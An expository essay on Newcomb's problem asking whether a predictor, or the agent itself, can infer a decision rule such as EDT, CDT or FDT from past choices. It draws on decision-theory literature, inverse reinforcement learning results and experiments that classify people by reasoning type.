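# Can a Predictor Infer an Agent's Decision Rule from Past Choices, and Can the Agent Know It?

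## Newcomb's problem and the idea of a decision rule

Newcomb's problem is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An agent chooses between two options after someone else has forecast the choice and set the reward based on that forecast. The physicist William Newcomb devised the problem in about 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Philosophers have mainly used it to test rival theories of rational choice, and after more than fifty years they still disagree about the answer. The problem also bears on what a good forecaster must know about an agent, and on what the agent can learn about itself from the forecaster's success.

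### The choice and the predictor's record

One of two boxes contains $1,000. The other is closed and contains either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the closed box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Some time ago, a predictor forecast your choice. He put the million in the closed box if he expected you to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected you to take both. You know these rules, but not what he forecast. Nozick added that the predictor also leaves the closed box empty if he expects you to decide at random, such as by flipping a coin.

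| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take only the closed box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The difficulty depends on your confidence in the predictor, and Nozick gave two grounds for that confidence. In his restatement, printed in Gardner's 1974 magazine column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, the predictor "has already correctly predicted your choices in many other situations" and has also correctly predicted what many other people did in this one. Nozick's 1969 version gives the same two grounds, and adds that you know of no mistake the predictor has made about you and that many of the other people are similar to you.

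Later versions of the problem often don't mention whether the predictor has predicted your own choices before. Bostrom (2001), in *The Meta-Newcomb Problem*, does, giving the predictor an excellent record of predicting "your choices". The textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* mentions only the many people who faced the boxes before you, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Causal Decision Theory* stipulates that the prediction is reliable. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, suggests that nobody should face the boxes more than once, since a repeat player would have a reason to influence the next prediction.

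The omission is harmless for most purposes, but it changes what the record is evidence of. A record of other people's choices between the boxes is a statistic about a group, and you still have to decide whether you are a typical member. Your own past choices in Nozick's version were about other things, so a record of them bears on the boxes only if something stable in you carries over from one situation to the next. Nozick did not say what that something is. He imagined the predictor as a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to test a theory of human psychology.

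### What each option is worth

Let R be the predictor's accuracy, the probability that his forecast is right given your choice. Neal assumes for simplicity that R is the same for one-boxers and two-boxers. This is a stronger condition than being right most of the time. If 95 people in every 100 took both boxes, a predictor who always forecast two-boxing would be right 95% of the time but wrong about every one-boxer.

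Evidential decision theory (EDT) ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on the act being done. Expected utility is the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities, and here we can measure value in dollars. If you one-box, the predictor foresaw this with probability R, and the million is there. If you two-box, the million is there only if he made a mistake, which has probability 1 − R, while the $1,000 is yours either way. So EDT gives these values:

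One-boxing: R × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

One-boxing has the higher expected value when 2R × $1,000,000 exceeds $1,001,000, or when R is greater than 0.5005. At R = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. The threshold is low because the closed box may hold a thousand times as much as the other box. Neal notes that if the prize were only ten times the sure amount, any R above 0.55 would be enough.

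Causal decision theory (CDT) ranks acts by the expected utility of what they cause. Your choice comes after the predictor has filled or not filled the closed box, so it cannot cause the million to be there. Call your probability that the million is there p. CDT uses the same p for both options:

One-boxing: p × $1,000,000

Two-boxing: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000, which equals p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

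Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing whatever p is, and therefore whatever R is. In the table above, the lower row pays more than the upper row in both columns, so decision theorists say that two-boxing "dominates".

Each calculation also has an informal argument behind it. One-boxers point out that nearly everyone who took only the closed box left with a million, and nearly everyone who took both left with a thousand. Two-boxers can reply with a story from *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Suppose a friend has seen inside the closed box and can signal which choice would be better for you. She will signal "both" whether the box is empty or full. Since you already know what she would advise, two-boxers argue, you should follow that advice. The same chapter compares the rich one-boxers to people who must press the button that matches their hair colour, where blondes get a million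 and dark-haired people get a thousand. Almost everyone who presses "blonde" gets rich, but dark-haired people never had a chance at the million.

Of the first 148 readers of Gardner's column who wrote in to resolve the paradox, 89 would take only the closed box, 37 would take both, and the rest proposed cheating or rejected the set-up. These readers chose to write in, so the ratio is weak evidence of what other people would do. Nozick favoured two boxes and presumed that everybody would join him if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal thinks he was wrong. Both are guessing about other people's behaviour. On the EDT formula, though, one-boxing with a 60% predictor is worth $600,000, against $401,000 for two-boxing, so someone who one-boxes on those grounds at 90% has no reason to stop at 60%.

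The EDT calculation has a gap, because R measures the predictor's accuracy with people in general, but the formula uses it as the probability that the predictor is right about you. One of Gardner's correspondents, the economist William Bamberger, complained that one-boxers compare the average payoffs of two groups of people when they ought to compare the payoffs available to one individual. Neal closes the gap by stipulating that, given your choice, nothing you know about yourself should change your estimate of the predictor's accuracy. This condition is demanding for someone who knows their own habits well, and much of the argument about self-knowledge is about whether it can hold.

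### Common causes and screening off

The payoffs also fit a table whose columns are "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", and in that table neither option dominates. Nozick considered and rejected a rule that might have settled the dispute by allowing dominance reasoning only when the acts leave the probabilities of the columns unchanged. The first table fails this condition because one-boxing makes a forecast of one-boxing more likely. Nozick rejected the rule because of cases like the following.

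In an example from Nozick, a man knows that his father is either S or T. S carried a gene that kills in middle age and that all his children inherit; T did not carry it. Whoever inherits the gene also inherits a tendency towards the scholarly life. The man is choosing between graduate school and professional baseball, and he would be somewhat happier as an academic whether or not he has the gene. Nozick called it "perfectly wild" to reason that the man should choose baseball because that would be a sign that T is his father. The choice is evidence about whether he has the gene, but it doesn't affect whether he has it. The smoking lesion, a standard case in which a defect causes both smoking and cancer, has the same structure. Nozick did not claim that his example settled Newcomb's problem. He wrote that anyone who argues from a clear case to an unclear one also has to explain why the unclear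 one is less clear.

The gene is a common cause, an earlier fact that influences two later ones and so makes them correlated although neither causes the other. In *The Direction of Time* (1956), the philosopher Hans Reichenbach held that whenever two events are correlated, either one causes the other or they have a common cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) works through his example of a touring theatre company. The leading man and the leading lady usually eat together, and on one night in ten the food is tainted. Each of them has a 0.8 probability of falling ill on those nights and a 0.1 probability on other nights. Overall, the probability that the leading lady is ill on a given night is 0.17. If you learn that the leading man is ill, you should raise it to about 0.43, because his illness suggests that the food was tainted.

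Now suppose you already know that the food was bad. The leading lady's probability of illness is 0.8, and it stays at 0.8 when you learn that the leading man is ill. In this case, the tainted food "screens off" one illness from the other.

In Newcomb's problem, your choice and the forecast are correlated. Your choice cannot have caused the forecast, because the forecast came first, and the forecast does not influence your choice, because you never see it. That leaves a common cause, some fact about you that the predictor detected and that later led you to choose as you did. If you knew that fact in full, it would screen off your choice from the forecast, so your probability that the million is in the box would be the same whichever option you took. EDT would then favour two-boxing by $1,000, as CDT does.

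However, Reichenbach's principle does not identify the common cause, or even guarantee that a particular common cause was at work on a given occasion. When both actors are ill, the probability that they ate tainted food is about 0.88; in the remaining cases, their illnesses are a coincidence. Similarly, a long run of correct forecasts is good evidence that something about you links your choices to the predictions, but it does not show what that something is.

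### What a predictor might know

At minimum, a successful predictor knows what you will choose. He may not know why, as when he sorts people by education or blood pressure and forecasts whatever people in that category usually do. He may instead know that you have a standing tendency to choose one way. A tendency differs from the act itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on CDT describes an agent who cultivates a disposition to one-box in advance and still chooses freely when the time comes. Or the predictor may know your beliefs and desires, such as how accurate you think he is and how much you want the money. Finally, he may know your decision rule, which is the procedure, such as EDT or CDT, that takes your beliefs and desires and returns a choice.

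An example shows why an agent's decision rule must be specified separately from its beliefs and desires. Anna follows EDT and Ben follows CDT. Both want as much money as possible, and both believe that the predictor does no better than a coin flip, so R = 0.5. Anna values one-boxing at $500,000 and two-boxing at $501,000, so she takes both boxes. Ben also takes both, as he would for any value of R. But if both came to believe that R is 0.9, Anna would switch to one box and Ben would not. An observer who had seen only their earlier choices could not have told which of them would switch.

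*A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (Sjölander 2026) builds a similar separation into a formal model of the problem. It has separate variables for the act, the decision theory the agent follows, the agent's picture of the world, and everything else the predictor relies on, such as age, sex and education. The act depends on the other three. If the predictor can read signs that the rule itself produces, perhaps in eye movements or brain activity, then a change in the agent's rule would change the forecast. If the predictor relies only on age, sex and education, he may be just as accurate about the current population, but his forecast would not change when an agent switched rules. His past record could look the same in both cases.

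*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) likewise gives the decision rule its own variable, separate from the decision, and lets the prediction depend on the rule. The difference between rule and decision is easiest to see in Transparent Newcomb, a variant where the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The rule must now specify what the agent does on seeing the million and on seeing an empty box. Neal describes two agents. The first takes one box if the million is there and both if it is not, so any forecast of its choice comes true. The second does the reverse, so no forecast of its choice can be right. A predictor who knew their rules would know all this beforehand, but neither agent's choice is settled until he has made his forecast and either filled the box or left it empty.

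Suppose Nozick's predictor has been right about you many times. His record might reveal the rule you choose by, or it might show only that he has found something that correlates with your choices. If exactly one choice is rational, perfectly rational people would all make it, and, as Neal remarks, the predictor's task would be trivial. Whether rationality makes an agent predictable in general is a separate question, because several choices may be equally reasonable or the agent may gain by surprising the predictor. You can also study the record yourself, and you might work out from it which type of agent you are, where a type is a class of agents who share a decision rule or a stable tendency. If you can do that before you choose, you may already have a good idea of what is in the closed box, and it is no longer obvious that you would learn anything new by taking one box.

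## What past choices reveal about a decision rule

Most of the choices a predictor could have watched you make, such as taking an umbrella, turning down a job or buying the cheaper kettle, have nothing to do with predictors. He could learn a good deal about what you want and believe from a long record of such choices, but not whether you follow EDT or CDT, because the two rules pick the same act in ordinary choices.

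### Where EDT and CDT agree

Take a set of possible states of the world, exactly one of which is actual, and suppose that your act has no influence on which one it is. Both rules value an act by averaging what it would be worth in each state. They differ only in the weights. EDT weights a state by its probability conditional on the act, a formula that *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* derives from an axiom of the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. CDT uses the state's plain probability:

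EDT: value of act A = sum over states S of V(A and S) × P(S given A)

CDT: value of act A = sum over states S of V(A and S) × P(S)

Suppose that none of your acts is evidence about the state, so that P(S given A) = P(S) for every act and every state. The two sums are then equal term by term, so each act has the same value under both rules, and both rules lead to the same choice whatever you want.

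The probabilities here are your own. Suppose the forecast gives a 30% chance of rain. A neighbour who sees you leave with an umbrella may raise her estimate, since the umbrella suggests you have seen a bad forecast. You already know the forecast, so taking the umbrella gives you no reason to raise yours, and for you it is an ordinary choice.

*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, a textbook, requires the states in an adequate decision matrix to be independent of the acts. A student deciding whether to study can't use "I pass" and "I fail" as her states, since studying affects which of them comes true. She can use "I would pass only if I studied" and "I would pass either way", which do not depend on what she decides. In ordinary problems it doesn't matter whether "independent" means causally or probabilistically independent, but in Newcomb's problem it does, because the contents of the closed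 box are causally but not probabilistically independent of your choice.

Sjölander states the same contrast in statistical notation. EDT maximises the average utility among agents who do a, written E(U | A = a). CDT maximises the average utility that would result if an outside intervention made everyone do a, written E(U(a)). The intervention changes nothing for agents who do a anyway, so the two averages can differ only if these agents differ from the others in some way that affects the utility they would get from a. Statisticians call this confounding, and without it the two rules recommend the same choice.

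CDT and EDT can recommend different acts even in ordinary-looking choices. In an example from *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* (2015), petting a kitten is evidence that you carry a parasite but doesn't cause the infection, so a CDT agent pets the kitten and an EDT agent doesn't. The rules still agree when the evidence an act provides is too weak to change the ranking of the options. For example, if the predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 50.04% of the time, both rules recommend taking both boxes.

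### A thousand ordinary choices and one Newcomb choice

Suppose an observer thinks you are equally likely to follow EDT or CDT. He knows that you want money and that you trust Newcomb's predictor. He also assumes that, whichever rule you follow, you mistakenly do the opposite of what it recommends 5% of the time.

The predictor first watches you make 1,000 ordinary choices between two options. EDT and CDT favour the same option each time, so under either rule you had a 0.95 probability of taking that option and a 0.05 probability of taking the other. The likelihood ratio, the factor by which an observation multiplies the odds, is therefore 1 for every choice, and the odds between the two rules are still even after all 1,000.

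Then he sees you take one box in Newcomb's problem. You would do that with probability 0.95 if you followed EDT and 0.05 if you followed CDT, so the odds that you follow EDT rise from 1:1 to 19:1, or 95%. If you one-box again and the slips are independent, the odds rise to 361:1, or 99.7%.

The ratio of 1 holds only if the two types are alike in other ways. In Sjölander's model of Newcomb's problem they can differ, since age, sex and education can affect which theory an agent follows, and the theory can affect the agent's picture of the world. If EDT appealed mostly to cautious people, cautious choices would shift the observer's odds a little toward EDT. He would then be relying on a statistic about a group, as he would if he guessed from the agent's accent.

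### More than two candidate rules

One-boxing is evidence against CDT, but it equally supports every rule on the observer's list that recommends one-boxing. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) proposes one such rule, FDT. An FDT agent asks which output of its decision procedure would have the best results, including the output's effects on anything that depends on the procedure. The predictor's forecast depends on it, so the agent one-boxes. In the smoking lesion case, the lesion that causes both smoking and cancer doesn't depend on the agent's procedure, so an FDT agent that enjoys smoking will smoke. An EDT agent refrains if it takes its own smoking as evidence of the lesion.

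Suppose the observer gives each of the three rules a probability of one third and keeps the 5% error rate. He sees an agent one-box and then sees it smoke:

| Rule | Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion | Probability after one-boxing | Probability after one-boxing and smoking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | One-boxes | Refrains | 48.7% | 4.8% |
| CDT | Two-boxes | Smokes | 2.6% | 4.8% |
| FDT | One-boxes | Smokes | 48.7% | 90.5% |

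Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that a rational agent cannot consistently both one-box and smoke. An observer who agreed with them would have only EDT and CDT on his list. He would conclude that the agent in the table had broken its rule by mistake once, either when choosing boxes or when deciding to smoke. Since the two mistakes are equally likely, he would again consider EDT and CDT equally likely. The first observer, who saw the same two choices, is 90% sure of a rule that is not on the second observer's list.

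Transparent Newcomb also separates FDT from EDT. Once an EDT agent has seen the million, its choice gives it no further evidence about the forecast. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* represents this as a blocked path between the decision and the payoff. The EDT agent therefore takes both boxes, like a CDT agent, whereas an FDT agent takes only the box with the million.

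Two-boxing rules can also be hard to tell apart. Sjölander defines CDT by average effects in a population and contrasts it with a "personal decision theory", under which each agent maximises the utility that an act would bring to that agent. Followers of both theories take both boxes, but they can choose differently in a version of the smoking problem where smoking suits most people but harms some. If everyone followed CDT as Sjölander defines it, everyone would smoke, whereas under the personal theory the people whom smoking harms would abstain. Sjölander suspects that some philosophers meant the personal version when they wrote about CDT.

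An observer can use further problems to distinguish any two rules that differ somewhere. But there is always another possible rule that matches EDT in every problem so far and departs from it in the next one, so the observer's conclusion always depends on which candidate rules he started with.

### Choosing as if by a rule

A record of past choices might at least show that an agent maximises expected utility of some kind, and representation theorems seem to be a way to establish this. The textbook chapter *Decision Theory* covers the two best-known theories behind these theorems, Leonard Savage's from 1954 and Jeffrey's.

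Savage started from preferences between acts, where an act is a list of what you would get in each state. His axioms require, for example, that these preferences not be circular, and that a preference between two acts not depend on states in which both give the same result. He proved that if your preferences satisfy all the axioms, you always prefer the act with the higher expected utility, given exactly one assignment of probabilities to states and one utility scale (apart from the choice of zero and unit). In Jeffrey's theory, you instead rank propositions, including propositions about what you do. The corresponding theorem also yields probabilities and utilities, but more than one pair may fit the same ranking.

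Both theorems establish that suitable numbers exist, but not that you have those numbers in your head or calculate with them. A trader might accept and reject bets by looking them up on a card that someone else prepared. Her preferences may still satisfy every axiom, in which case she chooses as if she maximised expected utility. Similarly, an agent who stored the square of each probability and took the square root before weighing the outcomes would make the same choices as one who stored the probabilities themselves.

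The "as if" matters even more for telling EDT from CDT. Savage weighted outcomes by the unconditional probability of each state, while Jeffrey used the probability of each state given the act. In ordinary problems these probabilities are equal, so the same preferences fit both descriptions.

A record of past choices can still count against expected utility. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea, with nothing else changing, fits neither theory. Passing such consistency tests is weaker evidence for expected utility, because the theorems assume preferences over a huge range of options, most of which nobody will ever face.

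### One policy, many explanations

The representation theorems assume a decision rule and derive the agent's beliefs and desires from his choices. If the rule can vary too, the choices rule out very few combinations of rule, beliefs and desires. For example, a CDT agent who would pay $2,000 to avoid feeling greedy prefers to leave the $1,000 behind, so he one-boxes without treating his choice as evidence of anything. The observer who started with even odds became 95% sure of EDT only because he had assumed that the agent cared about nothing except the money.

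Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general result of this kind while studying inverse reinforcement learning, the problem of having a machine infer what a person wants from what the person does. They made the generous assumption that the observer knows the person's whole policy, meaning what the person would do in every situation. The observer has to split this policy into a reward function, which scores acts by how much the person wants them, and a "planner", which represents all of the person's rationality and biases and turns any reward function into a policy. A pair fits if its planner turns its reward function into the person's policy.

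Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. The proof takes one line, since a planner can return that policy for every reward function.

Suppose the policy is to take one box and to drink tea at breakfast. At least three simple pairs of scores and planner fit it. In the first, the agent is fully rational. One-boxing and tea score 1, every alternative scores 0, and the planner picks the highest score. In the second, the agent is anti-rational. One-boxing and tea score -1, every alternative scores 0, and the planner picks the lowest score. In the third, the agent is indifferent to everything, and its planner returns one-boxing and tea whatever the scores are. We could not tell the rational agent from the anti-rational one by any observation, even though the first always gets what it wants most and the second always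 gets what it wants least.

Watching the agent in more situations does not help, because the observer already knows the whole policy. Preferring the simplest explanation does not identify the right pair either. Armstrong and Mindermann measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it. Running a pair's planner on its reward function produces the policy, so no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself. But given the policy, a few more lines of code are enough to write down any of the three pairs above, so they are among the simplest. Reversing the signs of a pair's planner and reward function also takes very little code, so a sensible account of what someone wants is about as simple as its exact opposite.

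These results assume a programming language in which such basic operations are short, since one could always invent a language that abbreviates the true pair to a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that a sensible account of a human being is much more complex than the three degenerate ones. Their evidence is that human biases are intricate and that people disagree about what counts as irrational. For instance, an irrelevant number can shift what people will pay for a product, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so a full account would have to include the size of that difference. The conjecture is plausible, but even without it, the near-tie in complexity between an account and its opposite shows that simplicity alone won't identify the right one.

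Armstrong and Mindermann respond to the difficulty by adding assumptions about the agent. People often agree when they judge each other's wants and mistakes, so they concluded that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. Researchers state their assumptions explicitly. A common one is that people are noisily rational, which means they choose better options more often, with probabilities that depend on the options' values. This fits many data sets but goes wrong when someone makes the same mistake repeatedly, because the method then infers that the person wanted the result. Other researchers have assumed a short list of specific biases, such as short-sighted planning, and inferred the bias and the preferences together. With such assumptions, researchers can again learn from choices, but their conclusions are only as good as the assumptions.

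A predictor who knew your whole policy could tell what you would do in front of Newcomb's boxes without knowing your rule. But if Nozick's predictor has only watched you in other situations, he knows only part of your policy and has to extend it to a new case.

### Knowing the rule but not the next choice

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, worked out how far an observer who already knows an AI system's decision rule can predict its new choices from a record of its past behaviour. They studied systems whose choices follow from a model of how the world works. The observer has seen the outcomes of each decision in one environment and wants to know what the system will decide after something changes. He can't see the system's model of the world, so he must consider every model that fits the record.

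Bellot and colleagues connect the record with the model by assuming that the system is "grounded", meaning that its beliefs about the results of each decision match the actual frequencies in the environment where the observer watched it. A grounded system may still be wrong about what happens in other environments, or right for unexpected reasons.

The preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of one minus that of the other, under the system's own model of the changed environment. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. A system is weakly predictable if the observer can rule out at least one decision because some alternative beats it in every model that fits the observer's data. It is strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. With only two decisions, the two conditions are equivalent.

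Their Theorem 1 covers a change that fixes some variable Z at a value z. Let c be whatever the system observes before deciding. For a decision d, let s be the share of recorded cases in which the system observed c and Z was already z, m the average utility in those cases, and q the share of cases in which Z had some other value. Let s*, m* and q* be the same numbers for the decision d*. The observer can rule out d* if and only if, for some other decision d, the first of these quantities is greater than the second:

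Lowest value of d: m × s ÷ (s + q)

Highest value of d*: (m* × s* + q*) ÷ (s* + q*)

The record doesn't show what the system expects in the cases counted by q and q* once Z is forced to z. To rule out d* with certainty, the observer must assume that in those cases d has the lowest possible utility, 0, and d* the highest, 1. If d is still better than d*, it is better in every model that fits the record. Otherwise, d is better in some of these models and d* in others.

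The condition is simpler when there is no context c and the utility Y is either 1, for a good outcome, or 0, for a bad one. Both denominators are then 1. If P_d stands for shares of the recorded cases under decision d, the smallest possible preference gap in favour of d is:

P_d(z and Y = 1) + P_d*(z and Y = 0) − 1

Bellot and colleagues apply this to a medical AI that chooses between two treatments, 0 and 1. Z records the patient's blood pressure and equals 1 in 40% of cases. Treatment 1 works for all of these patients and treatment 0 works for half. Among the remaining 60%, the treatments do equally well. Overall, treatment 1 works for 60% of patients and treatment 0 for 40%, so a grounded system trying to do the best for its patients would choose treatment 1 in the original environment.

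Now every patient starts taking a second drug that fixes Z at 1. The smallest possible gap in favour of treatment 1 is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4, and the smallest in favour of treatment 0 is 0 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. Both are negative, so the observer can't tell whether the system will stay with treatment 1 or switch to treatment 0, even though treatment 1 worked for every patient who already had Z = 1. At least two models that the system could have learned fit the record. In one, treatment 1 would help 80% of patients on the new drug and treatment 0 only 20%. In the other, treatment 0 would help 80% and treatment 1 only 40%.

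The simple formula also shows how much the record must cover. If the decision does not affect Z, the gap can be positive only when more than half of the recorded cases already had Z = z. Suppose 90% did, and in those cases d worked 90% of the time and d* worked 20% of the time. The smallest gap is then 0.81 + 0.72 − 1 = 0.53, so the observer can rule out d*. Records from several environments also help by narrowing the range of models. If the system knows that something has changed but the observer has no idea how, the observer cannot rule anything out from any record.

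Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the system's beliefs match the recorded frequencies only approximately, the two bounds in one version of the medical example fall to −0.55 and −0.88. If the system pursues a private measure of health that agrees with the official one in at least 90% of the cases officially counted as healthy, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the observer cannot assume any connection between the two measures, both bounds drop to −1, the lowest possible value, and the record is useless for this purpose.

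Bellot and colleagues take the decision rule as given throughout. Their system chooses the policy that would produce the most utility according to its model, which is a causal rule like CDT, and the main results leave only the model unknown. They show that an observer who knows the rule and has a perfect record of the system's behaviour in one environment may still be unable to predict its choice in another. An observer who was also unsure of the rule would have at least as many possibilities to consider, so the result does not show that behaviour reveals a rule.

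### Experiments that sort people by rule

Economists use people's choices to classify them by decision rule. They can do this because they fix or assume the subjects' incentives and then compare the choices with a limited set of candidate rules.

El-Gamal and Grether (1995), in *Are People Bayesian?*, studied 257 students at four Californian institutions. The experimenters used two bingo cages. Cage A held four balls marked N and two marked G, and cage B held three of each. The students knew that the chance of using cage A was one third, one half or two thirds, depending on the round. They saw six draws with replacement from one cage and had to say which cage the balls had more likely come from. About half of the students could earn $10 for a correct answer in one randomly chosen round, while the others received a flat fee. The students didn't learn whether their answers were right until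 the end.

With three starting chances and seven possible counts of N, there are 21 possible situations. A rule picks one of two cages in each situation, so there are 2,097,152 possible rules. El-Gamal and Grether considered only the 512 rules that set a cutoff for each starting chance and choose cage A when the number of Ns exceeds it. They assumed that each student used one of these rules throughout but sometimes answered at random. They assigned each student to the best-fitting rule and penalized each extra rule, because adding rules always improves the fit.

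Two rules explained the pooled data best overall. The procedure assigned 162 students to Bayes's rule, which correctly combines the starting chance with the draws, and 95 to "representativeness", which ignores the starting chance and picks the cage the sample resembles. When El-Gamal and Grether allowed a third rule, the split became 120 for Bayes's rule, 93 for representativeness and 44 for "conservatism", which gives the starting chance too much weight.

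The first two rules disagree in only two of the 21 situations: four Ns when cage A has a one-third chance, and three Ns when it has a two-thirds chance. Those situations produced 1,025 of the 4,520 answers. The other answers help estimate how often students make mistakes, but they can't distinguish these two rules, just as ordinary choices can't distinguish EDT from CDT. In simulations with a similar number of rounds per person, the procedure misclassified about 15% of artificial students following Bayes's rule. It classified 68% of the real students who could earn the bonus as following Bayes's rule, compared with 58% of those on the flat fee. At one college, representativeness was the more common rule.

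Costa-Gomes, Crawford and Broseta (2000), in *Cognition and Behavior in Normal-Form Games*, classified people by how they reason about an opponent. Their subjects played 18 two-person games against changing partners, without feedback, and earned money according to the results. The payoffs were hidden on a computer screen. Subjects could click to reveal one at a time, and the computer recorded what they looked at. Before the experiment the authors had fixed six of their nine candidate types; they added the other three at the suggestion of reviewers. These are the shares they estimated for the 45 subjects in the main treatment:

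| Type | How it chooses | Share from choices alone | Share from choices and look-ups |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | Best reply to a Naïve opponent | 50% | 44% |
| Naïve | Best reply to an opponent who is equally likely to do anything | 24%, together with Optimistic | 45% |
| Optimistic | Goes for the highest possible payoff | Counted with Naïve | 2% |
| D1 | Sets aside choices that are worse whatever happens, then treats the opponent's remaining choices as equally likely | 18% | 0% |
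| The other five | Includes altruists, pessimists and equilibrium players | 9% | 9% |

The Naïve and Optimistic types make the same choice in all 18 games, so repeating these games could never separate them by choices alone. Their look-ups differ, because a Naïve player has to compare payoffs that an Optimistic player can ignore. From choices alone, 38 of the 45 subjects had one type with a probability of at least 90%, but adding the look-ups changed the most likely type for 16 subjects, not counting those it only sorted into Naïve or Optimistic. A high probability in such a model means that one type is much more likely than the others on the list, given the model's assumptions. The second set of shares, estimated with the look-ups, is also uncertain. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that it depends on assumptions about how thinking guides looking, which they could not test.

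Earlier experiments by the economists Dale Stahl and Paul Wilson show the effect of the list. In one study, they included a "Worldly" type, which responds to an estimated mixture of other players, and confidently classified 17 of 48 subjects as Worldly and only one as L2. In another study, with similar games but no Worldly type, they classified 18 of 40 subjects as L2. The two studies had different subjects, who may have reasoned differently, but Costa-Gomes and colleagues think the change in the list is the most important reason for the contrast with their own results.

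Researchers can avoid fixing the list of candidate rules in advance, or they can design tests in which the rules predict different choices. Houser, Keane and McCabe (2004) took the first approach in *Behavior in a Dynamic Decision Problem*, using a statistical procedure that infers both the number of rules in a population and what the rules are like. It sorted their subjects into three types, including "Near Rational" and "Fatalist". Costa-Gomes and Crawford took the second approach in *Cognition and behavior in two-person guessing games*. They tested leading rules from the literature but varied the payoffs across 16 games so that these rules would predict very different guesses.

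None of these experiments was designed to separate EDT from CDT, although games between similar people could do it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if neither does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which the players are psychological twins who know that they think alike, so each player's cooperation is good evidence of the other's. A student in the 18-game experiment who believed that her partners thought like her might have followed EDT and treated her own choice as evidence of theirs. No type on the list reasons that way, so the analysis would have assigned her to another type and counted any choices that didn't fit it as mistakes.

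## Forecasting a choice without knowing the rule behind it

The economists in those experiments sorted people by decision rule, but a predictor in Newcomb's problem only has to forecast whether you will take one box or two. He can do this using statistics about people who resemble you, even if the resemblance has little to do with how you decide.

### Forecasting from categories

Neal describes how such a predictor could work without exotic technology. The predictor divides people into categories by observable traits. One of Neal's categories consists of people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are less than 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. A person may have or lack each of these four traits, so they define 16 categories. Taking a philosophy course may well influence the choice between the boxes. Height probably doesn't,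 but shorter people are more often women, so if women and men tend to choose differently, height still improves the forecast.

The method works only if some categories contain a larger share of one-boxers than others. Neal thinks it would be a coincidence if they didn't, since groups differ on average in almost everything, including skill at backgammon and fondness for popcorn. A broad group such as philosophy students probably contains plenty of both one-boxers and two-boxers, so the predictor combines several traits to get a narrower category, where one choice is more likely to predominate.

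For each category, he estimates w, its share of the population, and q, the proportion of its members who would take one box. He then chooses p, the probability with which he forecasts one-boxing for a member. If p is 0.3, for example, he randomly picks 30% of the category's members and forecasts one-boxing for them and two-boxing for the rest. His forecasts within a category are therefore unrelated to what individual members do, and all his skill comes from using different values of p for different categories.

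Let R₁ be his accuracy with people who take one box and R₂ his accuracy with people who take both. The sums run over all the categories:

R₁ = sum of (w × q × p) ÷ sum of (w × q)

R₂ = sum of (w × (1 − q) × (1 − p)) ÷ sum of (w × (1 − q))

In the first equation, w × q is the fraction of the population who belong to a given category and would one-box. The predictor is right about a proportion p of them. Adding up the people he is right about across categories and dividing by all the one-boxers gives R₁. The second equation does the same for two-boxers.

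### Making the two accuracies equal

Neal's main example has two categories:

| | Category 1 | Category 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the population (w) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Proportion who one-box (q) | 0.05 | 0.55 | |
| One-boxers, as a share of everyone | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Two-boxers, as a share of everyone | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.85 |

The obvious policy is to forecast the majority choice in each category, which is two-boxing in category 1 and one-boxing in category 2. The predictor is then right about the one-boxers in category 2 and the two-boxers in category 1, so R₁ = 0.11 ÷ 0.15 = 0.733 and R₂ = 0.76 ÷ 0.85 = 0.894.

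Newcomb's problem usually has a single accuracy R for both choices. The predictor can make his two accuracies equal by still forecasting one-boxing for everyone in category 2 and also forecasting it for a randomly chosen 13.9% of category 1. He then predicts a few more of the one-boxers correctly and fewer of the two-boxers, and both accuracies are 0.770. No other choice of p gives a higher equal accuracy with these two categories. At R = 0.770, EDT values one-boxing at $770,000 and two-boxing at $231,000, so two crude categories are enough to make EDT and CDT disagree.

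The predictor sometimes has to forecast a choice that most people in a category don't make. In another of Neal's examples, category 1 is a tenth of the population and 40% of its members one-box, while nobody in category 2 does. The highest equal accuracy is 0.941, which the predictor reaches by forecasting one-boxing for 94.1% of category 1 and for nobody else. As a result, 60% of the people who find the million also take the $1,000. But 94% of one-boxers find the million and only 6% of two-boxers do, so R can be high even when most forecasts of one-boxing are wrong.

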